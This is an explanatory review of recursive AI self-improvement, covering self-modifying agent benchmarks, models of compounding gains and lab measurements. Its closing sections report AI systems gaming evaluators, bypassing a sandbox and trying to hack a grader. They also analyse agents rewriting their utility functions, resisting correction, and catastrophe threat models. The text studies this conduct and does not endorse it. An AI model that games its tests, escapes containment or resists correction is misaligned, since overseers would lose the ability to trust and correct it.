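Wang and colleagues compared the three systems, starting each from the same agent and limiting each to 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, they used two open models in the same roles.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Computing time (CPU-hours) | Polyglot subset | Computing time (CPU-hours) |
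| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 40.0% | none | 20.3% | none |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

All three improved on the starting agent. The differences between them are much less certain, because a difference of 3.4 percentage points on 60 tasks amounts to only two tasks. The reduction in computing time is clearer, but part of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel rather than from better choices.

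In a larger experiment, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The share of tasks its agent solved rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, but these same tasks had guided the search. Wang and colleagues then used the 207 tasks in SWE-bench Lite that are not in SWE-bench Verified. On those, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over.

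The paper describes this agent as reaching human-level performance in agent design. On the same 207 tasks, SWE-agent, a leading human-designed scaffold, scored 39.6% with the same model, a difference of one task. The results support the claim that the two scaffolds were about equally good at this benchmark, but not that the system can design software in general as well as people do.

### Making the editing procedure editable

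In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, handwritten procedure turns test results into instructions for the next modification. *Hyperagents* puts this procedure into the code that agents can change. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The procedures for choosing parents and testing agents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

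On Polyglot, this added freedom made little difference. Over five runs, the median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the original machine's result. Two other tasks better tested whether the system could manage without a procedure designed for coding. In one, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, they wrote reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated robot learns to move. The table gives median scores on new tasks; the maximum score for predicting acceptance is 1.

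| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent failed to give its answers in the required format, so its zeros do not show that the language model knew nothing about papers, and part of the gain came from fixing the format. Hyperagents did not differ statistically significantly from the version that people had adapted by hand. The more modest conclusion is that self-modification could replace this manual work.

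*Hyperagents* also tests the meta agent separately. It keeps a meta agent fixed, lets it produce up to 50 task agents for a new problem (grading solutions to olympiad mathematics questions), and measures how much better the best one is than the first. The original meta agent had a median gain of zero, while meta agents from the earlier runs on papers and robots achieved large gains. Since the meta agents couldn't change during this test, the difference can't come from further self-modification.

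### Better evidence for each edit

The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines base each modification on one failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. An agent can compare its attempts at several tasks to find a shared weakness, or compare its failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. Both use records the search has already collected, so they need no additional tests.

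Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on five parts of its code because one of them is faulty. A guess has a one-in-five chance of finding the fault. If a second failed task has the same cause and depends on only one of those five parts, comparing the two failures identifies the faulty part. Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons raise the chance of a successful repair in a simple model of this kind. The proof assumes that the comparisons identify real causes, but a language model reading long records may not find them.

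Liu and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. Both systems in the table had 200 tests and made 24 modifications. For the last two rows, they took the agents from the Polyglot search and tried them on other benchmarks without changing them further.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
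| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, selected tasks | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, selected tasks | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Polyglot gain is far too large to be luck alone, and with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent solved 96.9% of the full benchmark. But its advantage over the Huxley-Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is only three tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited them to few independent runs. Without comparisons between agents, their system scored 74.6% on the Polyglot subset, less than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither kind of comparison. Either the remaining parts of the method do some harm, or results vary by several points from run to run.

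The choice of model can matter more than the search. On these 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent scored 68.3% with the 2026 model, compared with the 56.7% that the Huxley-Gödel Machine had reached with GPT-5 mini. The starting agents may not have been identical, but replacing the model probably raised the score more than hundreds of tests and dozens of rewrites had.

### Cheaper tests and fairer comparisons

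Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, try to reduce the time and money spent on testing, which they identify as the main bottleneck. In their system, SIFT, a judge scores proposed changes to the code, and only the most promising agents attempt the benchmark. They report better results than earlier tree searches on the full Polyglot benchmark, with less computing time and lower charges for model use. The judge becomes part of the evaluator, so a good change that it scores too low may never be tested on the benchmark.

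*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* found that when language models design agents, the agents' gains rarely justify the cost of designing and running them. Comparisons between systems should therefore include cost. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving the old and new improvers the same starting information and reporting their gains on new tasks against the number of tests, the amount of text the model processes and the computing time. Counting generations is not enough, because one agent may take much longer than another to produce its successor.

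Tests of two systems from 2026 compared improvers from the same starting point, with different results. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), the original improver raised a system's average score on four benchmarks by 4.9 points, while an improver that had itself been updated raised the same system's score by 7.2 points with the same budget. This is a direct sign of a better improver, but it comes from one system. The other system, AIDE², keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* reports that the developers tested two agents as improvers, one discovered by AIDE² and one designed by people, running each three times. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive.

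### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

Many of these results depend on SWE-bench Verified, which specialists no longer consider a reliable measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

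These faults don't invalidate every gain. If the model remembers a solution from its training, both the starting agent and the final one can use it, so memory alone doesn't explain the difference between their scores. But a new scaffold might help the model recall solutions or produce the output a faulty test requires, and a search that rewards passing tests would keep such changes. The search may also reject a good agent because its correct solutions fail faulty tests.

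Results on other benchmarks are therefore more informative. Wang and colleagues tested their agent on the lighter version of SWE-bench-Live, which has more recent tasks. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini, it solved 27.0% of them, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader. They give no score for the starting agent, so it isn't clear how much of this result came from self-modification.

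## Whether successive improvements compound

The gains from recursive self-improvement may grow or shrink with each generation, depending on the recursive gain, g. This is the further improvement that one unit of improvement produces in the next generation.

If g is 0.5, a first improvement of one unit leads to another half unit in the next round, then a quarter, and so on. The total, S, consists of the first unit plus g times a copy of the same series, so

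S = 1 + g × S, which gives S = 1 / (1 − g).

| Recursive gain | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 1.1 | 3.31 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

In Yampolskiy's example, a compiler gains 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second. Its recursive gain, the second gain divided by the first, is 0.15. If that ratio held for every later pass, the total gain would approach only about 23.5%.

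The first few rounds are weak evidence of how a process will behave in the long run. After three rounds, a process with a limit of 10 has reached 2.71 and one with no limit has reached 3.31, a difference that benchmark noise could easily hide. The recursive gain may also change between rounds, so even an accurate measurement applies only to the rounds measured.

### Growth that runs away

The series doesn't account for how long each round takes. If the first round takes a year, each later round takes half as long as the one before, and every round adds one unit of improvement, then infinitely many rounds fit into two years.

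Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, study when growth of this kind is possible. In the simplest case, a capability I grows at the rate

k × I^p,

where k is a constant and p describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if p is greater than 1.

For example, suppose capability I starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year. With p = 1/2, capability reaches 4 after 20 years. With p = 1, growth is exponential and capability reaches about 7.4 in the same time. With p = 2, capability reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years, and becomes infinite after ten years.

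No computer can have infinite capability, so a value of p above 1 can describe only part of the process. Jafari and colleagues derive ceilings on growth from power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth. Genewein and colleagues expect such limits to bend the growth curve into an S shape long before it becomes infinite, but they do not know where it would bend.

A quantity that doubles every year grows by a larger amount each year, but its logarithm grows by the same amount each year. Two people who measure progress on different scales can therefore agree about what a series of AI systems can do but disagree about whether progress is accelerating.

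### Rising difficulty, losses and delay

Research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Some improvements also never reach the next system, and the rest take time to get there. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines these effects in one model. He measures capability by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks, on a logarithmic scale, and uses three quantities:

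- a is how much a gain in capability would raise research productivity if all the benefit reached the next system.
- χ is the share of the benefit that survives testing, integration and training.
- σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises.

A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if

R = χ × a / σ

is greater than 1, and fades if it is less than 1. R therefore plays the role of g in the series above, although Burtsev gives the name "recursive gain" to a.

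Suppose capability rises by 0.1, a is 3, and half the benefit gets through. Research productivity then rises by 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, or about 16%. If σ is 2, rising difficulty lowers productivity by 0.2 on the same scale, so R is 0.75. A better testing process that let 80% of the benefit through would raise R to 1.2, even if the AI were no more capable.

In this model, hiring more researchers would speed up progress but leave R unchanged, because they would also use up the easy ideas faster. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that R exceeds 1, and a process with R just above 1 may at first look like ordinary progress.

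Delay limits how fast improvements compound. A small gain can grow by at most a factor of R in the time an improvement takes to improve research, however many researchers there are. If R is 1.5 and that time is six months, the gain can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 per year.

Burtsev simulates several values of a, with a delay of half a year. He sets a ceiling that research can approach but not pass, and places AGI (artificial general intelligence) halfway to that ceiling and ASI (artificial superintelligence) 80% of the way. To match expert surveys, he sets the model so that AGI arrives after 24 years without feedback.

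| a | Highest value of R | Years until AGI | Years until ASI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

When a is 0.5, gains never compound, but feedback still makes ASI arrive about 22 years earlier. When a is 3, R rises above 1 for a while, then falls back below 1 well before AGI. In every run, rising difficulty eventually pushes R below 1 because the ceiling is fixed. A scientific breakthrough could raise the ceiling and start another period of compounding.

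These are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration, and no direct measurements of a, χ or σ exist.

Improvements can also compound across organizations. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two competing laboratories leads to another 0.6 units there and 0.5 units at the other, which copies its methods. Neither laboratory could sustain growth alone, but together they produce 1.1 new units from each one. In Burtsev's simulations, a group of laboratories that share improvements freely moves from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for more secretive ones, even though the open group puts in 20% less effort.

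### The best program within reach

Wang's procedure stops improving when it reaches the best program in the set, regardless of the recursive gain along the way. Some tasks have a known optimum, such as Yampolskiy's example of checkers, which computers have solved completely, so no program can play it better. The sorting tuner has a similar limit, because any routine needs at least a certain number of comparisons on average to sort a random list.

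A program that does many things can reach a limit on some of them before others. For example, if a routine uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, further work can at most double its speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how reaching limits at different times could produce a "growth spurt".

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement reduces it to 50.5, and no later improvement can bring it below 50. Progress would look explosive to anyone who measured only the second process.

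Yampolskiy also offers an argument that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. If a program that can't solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. This argument works only if "can solve" allows unlimited time. A program that needs a thousand years to solve a problem directly might spend one year rewriting itself and then solve it in an hour.

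Physics sets more general limits, because computation takes energy and matter, and signals can't travel faster than light. Yampolskiy thinks current systems are probably very far from these limits, so self-improvement could still produce large gains before reaching them.

Yampolskiy's convergence theory is a separate conjecture about where self-improvement would end. If intelligence has an upper limit, systems with different origins might all reach it and then shorten their code to run faster, until they all had the same smallest program. He expects this program to be a practical variant of Hutter's AIXI. He concedes that the systems would not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if there is more than one smallest program, or if the systems are adapted to different environments.

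### Experiments and hardware

An AI researcher that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person still has to wait for experiments. If waiting for results takes half of a project's time, instant thinking would only double the project's speed.

Experiments already take up most of the computing power used in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. It is unclear how much having more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive.

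Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic that AI could keep up as research gets harder. Keeping chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours or weeks if it had the computers. The extra copies would help with the thinking, but they would compete with experiments for computers.

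Hardware can also delay the use of better software. Burtsev considers a case in which ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the available power grows by about 28% per year. In his simulation with a = 3, software alone would take 11.8 years to get from AGI to ASI. If the world has twice the computing power AGI needs when AGI arrives, the same formulas give a total of about 15.6 years. If it has eight times as much as AGI needs, hardware causes no delay.

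*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that many kinds of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. For example, a laboratory that assigns more agents to a problem gets more repeated work. This is plausible, but such losses slow improvement and don't necessarily stop it from compounding. In Burtsev's terms, χ can be well below 1 while R is above 1.

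### Training on a system's own judgements

A language model can generate answers, judge them, and train on those it thinks best. Without outside information, the gains may soon run out.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers each of ten questions many times. On seven of them, it gives the right answer 80% of the time. On the other three, it is right only 20% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer. Its average score is 62%. If it trains on its own most common answers until it always gives them, it gets seven questions right and three wrong, for a score of 70%. A second round changes nothing, because the model already gives its most common answer every time.

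Zhang and colleagues, who constructed the program that simulates its own code, find the same pattern in experiments with language models. When a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a method called Self-Refine, the improvement levels off after a few rounds. In other experiments they review, models that revised their reasoning without outside feedback often made it worse.

Training on generated text can also lose information, a problem known as model collapse. If a rare phrase appears in 1% of a model's outputs and the next model trains on a random sample of 100 outputs, there is about a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. A model trained without the phrase can't pass it on, and other rare phrases may be lost the same way in every generation.

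Yampolskiy reports a more general result by Matt Mahoney. If a program produces its successors without any input, the first program and n are enough to reconstruct the nth successor. A number up to a million takes about 20 bits to write, so a million generations add at most about 20 bits of information, apart from a fixed overhead.

Despite this limit, a closed system can become much more capable by computing the consequences of what it already has, provided its method of checking them is sound. For example, a table of the best move in every checkers position contains little information in this sense, since a short program could calculate it from the rules. But looking up a move takes far less time than working it out.

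### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improvement in language models stalls for a deeper reason. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that simple machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, but machines above some critical size can build others at least as complex. Such a machine contains a description of itself, which it both copies and uses as building instructions.

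By analogy, they conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with a unit that can obtain a description of itself, simulate its own operation, and use the result to choose a change. They call this the "introspection threshold". In their formal version, the program simulates its own code for at most T steps, an evaluator scores the result, and a modifier writes the successor.

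The formal version assumes that the evaluator and modifier always finish and return a result, that the simulation stops after a limited number of steps, and that the system is finite and self-contained, so it can't rely on an outside copy of its own description. Under these assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove that complete self-modification requires a working program, a description of the whole program, and something that can read the description and run it. They do not prove that a system with these parts will improve, since that depends on its evaluator and modifier.

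They argue that current language models probably fall below the threshold. A model's weights (the billions of numbers it learns in training) are far too large to fit into the text it can read at once, and there is no established evidence that a deployed model can inspect and control them. An agent that rewrites its scaffold also does not change the model, which does most of its reasoning.

But in a laboratory, engineers outside the model can store its weights, train a successor and compare the two, although neither model can describe itself. A program can also rewrite every part of itself without its improvements compounding. Such a program might have a recursive gain of 0.1, while one that can change only its training data might have a gain of 1.1. The threshold may therefore matter for a fully independent machine, but it doesn't limit AI research in general.

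### When the training process improves

Scaffold-rewriting systems leave the language model unchanged. A more powerful loop would improve how the model learns, so that the next model starts out more capable.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses Gemini language models to write variants of a program, which automatic tests then score. DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. If a later Gemini model were trained with the faster routine and then used in AlphaEvolve, the system would be running on a model it had helped train. But DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each round of feedback took months. The 1% saving also doesn't show whether the later model finds better improvements than the earlier one did.

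In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and a rule determines how it adjusts after each experience. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, also at DeepMind, automated the discovery of such a rule in work published in *Nature* in 2025. They trained many agents in simulated environments and adjusted the rule according to how well the agents learned. The resulting rule did better on Atari video games than rules designed by people. Here the improved rule did train the agents in the next round, and their experience improved it further. The method that adjusted the rule stayed fixed, however, so the system became better at playing games but not at discovering rules.

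AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, is a clearer example of repeated gains. As Genewein and colleagues describe, it uses a neural network to guide a search for good moves, then trains the network on the results, and the improved network guides the next search. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go this way, while its design stayed fixed. It avoided the problem of training on its own judgements because the rules of each game determine who has won, but few research questions have answers that can be checked so quickly and reliably.

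### A loop through the whole research process

K. Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI can speed up its own development as a collection of tools and services within a research process, rather than as a single agent that rewrites itself. People and different AI systems write code, run tests and build the next products, and none of these systems has to modify itself. Burtsev takes the same view and treats recursive self-improvement as a property of the whole research system, including its people.

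Cunningham and colleagues model recursive self-improvement using ideas from the economics of growth. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method needs half as much computing to train a model to a given level. Efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. Existing discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better methods produce more capable models that help with research.

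A rise in efficiency can affect the rate of new improvements through existing discoveries and through better models. Both effects can be measured as elasticities, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by less than 1% in total, the growth rate falls over time unless other inputs, such as researchers or computers, keep increasing. If the total is exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it is more than 1%, growth accelerates even without additional outside inputs. For example, an effect of 0.4% through existing discoveries and 0.5% through better models gives a total of 0.9%, so growth would slow without more outside inputs.

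In traditional industries, from farming to computer chips, the first effect alone falls well short of 1%. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even fully automating research may not lead to Good's intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding ideas rises fast enough.

Better AI also creates an economic feedback loop by bringing in revenue that pays for more computers and data. Yampolskiy cites Hall's suggestion that an AI might do better to earn money and buy improved hardware than to compete with a company like Intel at designing it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth explodes if technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years.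 This result assumes full automation of software research, which no laboratory has achieved.

Acceleration may also be confined to certain tasks. Researchers can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but not whether a new medicine works. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate while the broad ones keep improving at their old pace.

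### What the laboratories measure

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The share of work that Claude leads is difficult to convert into speed. If it measured working time, and Claude freed people from all of that work without creating other work, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much. The true effect could be smaller if people spend time checking the results, or larger if Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

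Other measures show a similar gap between activity and results. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the amount of code Anthropic's engineers added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Technical workers in one survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the figure at about 4. Both productivity estimates are people's judgments of their own work, and more code does not mean proportionally more discoveries.

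OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that researchers have adopted these tools quickly, but the share may still be modest if it started very small.

In tests of research ability, recent models generally do better on optimization problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they rarely succeed at complex debugging. A laboratory needs both skills, so the weaker one may limit the whole process.

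None of these is a measurement of recursive gain. To estimate that gain, a laboratory would have to compare how much successive models speed up the same research, then measure how much that research improves the next model.

### An estimate of the recursive gain

Cunningham and colleagues attempt such a calculation with public data by multiplying the strengths of three links. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

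| Link | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| From research effort to algorithmic efficiency | 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency |
| From efficiency to capability | 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index |
| From capability to research effort | Each point makes research about 9% more productive |

On these figures, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which raises research productivity by about 0.6% and eventually brings another 0.6% gain in efficiency. The recursive gain is therefore about 0.6. By the series formula, an improvement from outside the loop eventually produces a total gain about 2.4 times its own size. For acceleration to sustain itself, each point would have to make research at least 15% more productive, rather than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the process has not reached this level, though the 9% figure has probably been rising.

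The conclusion depends heavily on the first link, which compares how fast efficiency and research effort have grown and assumes that both have tripled each year. Published estimates of efficiency growth vary widely, so the next table repeats the calculation with other values for that growth and leaves the remaining figures unchanged.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain per point needed for acceleration | Recursive gain if each point adds 9% |
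| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 15% | 0.6 |
| 6 times | 9% | 0.95 |
| 10 times | 7% | 1.2 |

By the highest estimate, AI research would already be past the threshold. Faster growth in research effort makes the threshold harder to reach. If efficiency has tripled each year but effort has grown sixfold, each point would have to make research 25% more productive to reach it.

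The 9% figure comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second method, based on what laboratories spend on running AI for research. Earlier studies suggest that one more point on the index has the same effect as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If laboratories spend 10% of their research budgets on running AI researchers, each point raises total research effort by only 1.5% to 3%, for a recursive gain of 0.1 to 0.2. To match the 9% figure, laboratories would have to spend 30% to 60% of their research budgets this way.

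In a July 2026 note for METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill described the calibration as "very loose" (METR, 2026). They found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They asked laboratories to publish more data about their research. The September version of the paper still had no figures for the share of research spending that goes to running AI.

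## Goals, tests and the risk of losing control

If a programmer got a sign wrong in the sorting tuner's meta-objective, the tuner would look for slower sorting routines and get better at finding them. No guarantee of optimality rules out this kind of mistake, because each one holds whatever the objective measures. Wang's loop reaches the program with the best score, a Gödel machine raises the expected value of its utility function, and a learner with low regret earns nearly as much reward as the best strategy in its comparison set. If the score, utility function or reward is badly chosen, a better procedure optimizes for the wrong thing more effectively.

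A program that can rewrite all of its code can also rewrite its objective. Whether it would do so depends on how it evaluates the change.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent that chooses two things at each step. One is an action in the world. The other is the utility function, or the policy (its rule for choosing actions), that it will use from the next step on. They let the agent make any such change at any time, which overestimates what real systems can do. The utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less:

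total value = u(1) + γ × u(2) + γ² × u(3) + …,

where u(1), u(2) and so on are the scores and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

In one of their examples, a program plays chess by sending its moves as text, but a bug also lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that each game is one step, that a win scores 1 and anything else 0, and that γ is 0.9. Winning every game would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so a program that wins 60% of its games can expect 6. Suppose also that after the rewrite the program would play carelessly and lose every game, since all moves would score equally well.

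| Agent | Function that scores later games | Policy it assumes will play them | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one in force at the time | Either the present or the new one | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The one that will really be in use | 6 | 0 | Keeps it |

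Everitt and colleagues prove that the optimal choice for a hedonistic agent is to switch to the constant function, because it then gets a perfect score forever. After the switch, the agent might act only to keep itself running, which could make it hard to stop, or it might be indifferent to being shut down.

An ignorant agent predicts that it will keep acting as it does now, however it rewrites itself. It therefore has no reason to make or avoid a rewrite, and may ruin itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues include physical damage among these accidents, such as a Mars rover driving into a rock and harming its own computer.

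A realistic agent predicts what the rewritten program would do and judges the result by its present utility function. A Gödel machine has the same structure. The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function in every situation that actually arises. The proof is by induction. A new policy that would act worse after some possible observation has a lower expected value now, so an agent choosing optimally won't adopt it. It may still adopt harmless changes, such as code that picks the same moves in less time.

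Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. Everitt and colleagues confirm this for realistic agents, but their results for the other two kinds show that an agent needs more than intelligence. It must also foresee the effects of a rewrite and judge them by its present utility function. An earlier theorem by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, which is also true for ignorant agents.

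The theorem is of limited use for self-improvement because it assumes that the agent's first policy is already optimal, which leaves only running time to improve. A program that starts out mediocre would have to estimate whether a more capable successor will keep its objective, and the theorem does not cover how accurate that estimate would be.

### When the protected goal is wrong

Suppose the owners of the chess program want it to teach beginners by keeping games close instead of trying to win. It would then win only half its games. This change would lower the value from 6 to 5 under its current utility function, so a realistic agent would resist it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it, and Everitt and colleagues list the lack of corrigibility as a problem with realistic agents.

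If designers want a realistic agent's utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. If they make it try apparently inferior actions from time to time so that it discovers its mistakes, it may remove that behaviour because those actions lower expected utility. Protecting the objective is therefore useful only to the extent that the designers got it right at the start.

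### How selection finds faults in a test

A realistic chess program would keep its utility function but might still alter the software that reports who won. Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't rule this out, because the utility function stays the same and only its input is false.

Programs that test rewrites before accepting them depend on an evaluator, and repeated selection is good at finding an evaluator's faults. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 contains a change that produces full marks whatever the program does. A search that tries 80 candidates has about an 8% chance of including one, and a search of 2,000 has about an 86% chance. Once the search accepts such a candidate, no candidate that performs the task properly can score higher. Random edits are enough to produce such a change, even if the improver isn't designed to exploit the evaluator.

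Retesting exposes a lucky score but not an exploit, because an exploit gets full marks every time. Exploits also tend to make up a larger share of the changes that pass the test as a search goes on. If 20 candidates in 1,000 are real improvements at first and one exploits the test, about 5% of the changes that pass are exploits. When the easy improvements have run out, and only one candidate in 1,000 is a real improvement while one still exploits the test, half are exploits.

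The law professor Peter Salib describes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) how programs that lost points for being killed in video games learned to crash the game just before they lost. Google DeepMind's list of such failures had 83 entries at the time.

Self-rewriting programs have also produced such cases. STOP's developers measured how often code written by language models bypassed a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit what the code could do. Well under 1% of the programs did so. In a separate experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. One agent earned a perfect score by defeating the test without solving the problem.

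In a much larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents also tried to hack into the grader scoring them. METR investigated and concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked. The agents were not rewriting themselves, so the incident is evidence of how capable systems behave in tests and bears only indirectly on self-improvement.

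Programmers can put the evaluator where candidate programs can't edit it and keep some tests hidden. This blocks direct tampering, but a hidden test can have the same flaw as a visible one. For example, if both check only the format of a program's output, a program that prints well-formatted nonsense passes both.

### The argument from self-improvement to catastrophe

Good's argument concluded that there would be an intelligence explosion. Arguing that the explosion would be catastrophic requires further premises about the goals of the resulting systems and people's ability to control them.

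| Premise | Support |
| --- | --- |
| 1. AI systems will be able to do all the research needed to build more capable successors. | Experiments cover parts of this work, such as rewriting scaffolds and speeding up code. The rest is conjecture. |
| 2. They will do it, either unprompted or because developers have them do it. | Laboratories build systems for this purpose. That a system would do it unprompted is conjecture. |
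| 3. The gains will compound until the systems are far more capable than people. | Conjecture. Theorems show only what follows from a given strength of feedback. |
| 4. The systems' goals will conflict with people's basic interests. | Experiments show that trained systems can acquire unintended goals. That the conflict will be serious is conjecture. |
| 5. The systems will resist correction and gather resources. | A theorem covers protection of the utility function by an idealized agent. The claim about resources rests on informal argument. |
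| 6. Safeguards will fail, and people will be unable to recover. | Conjecture. |

In one of the experiments behind the fourth premise, researchers trained a program to open chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then gave the program twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected every key, although half were useless. The reward was correct, but the program had learned to pursue something that was only correlated with it during training. Salib and others call this goal misgeneralization, though collecting spare keys is far from a serious conflict with human interests.

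In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that every step needs its own evidence. On the fifth premise, they accept that more resources and continued operation could help a system achieve many different goals. But they deny that every capable system must therefore seek power or resist intervention, since this depends on the system and its constraints. On the last premise, they note that even an unprecedented disaster needn't kill everyone, because people live in many places and under different conditions. They also describe a slower route that doesn't require a single disaster, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back.

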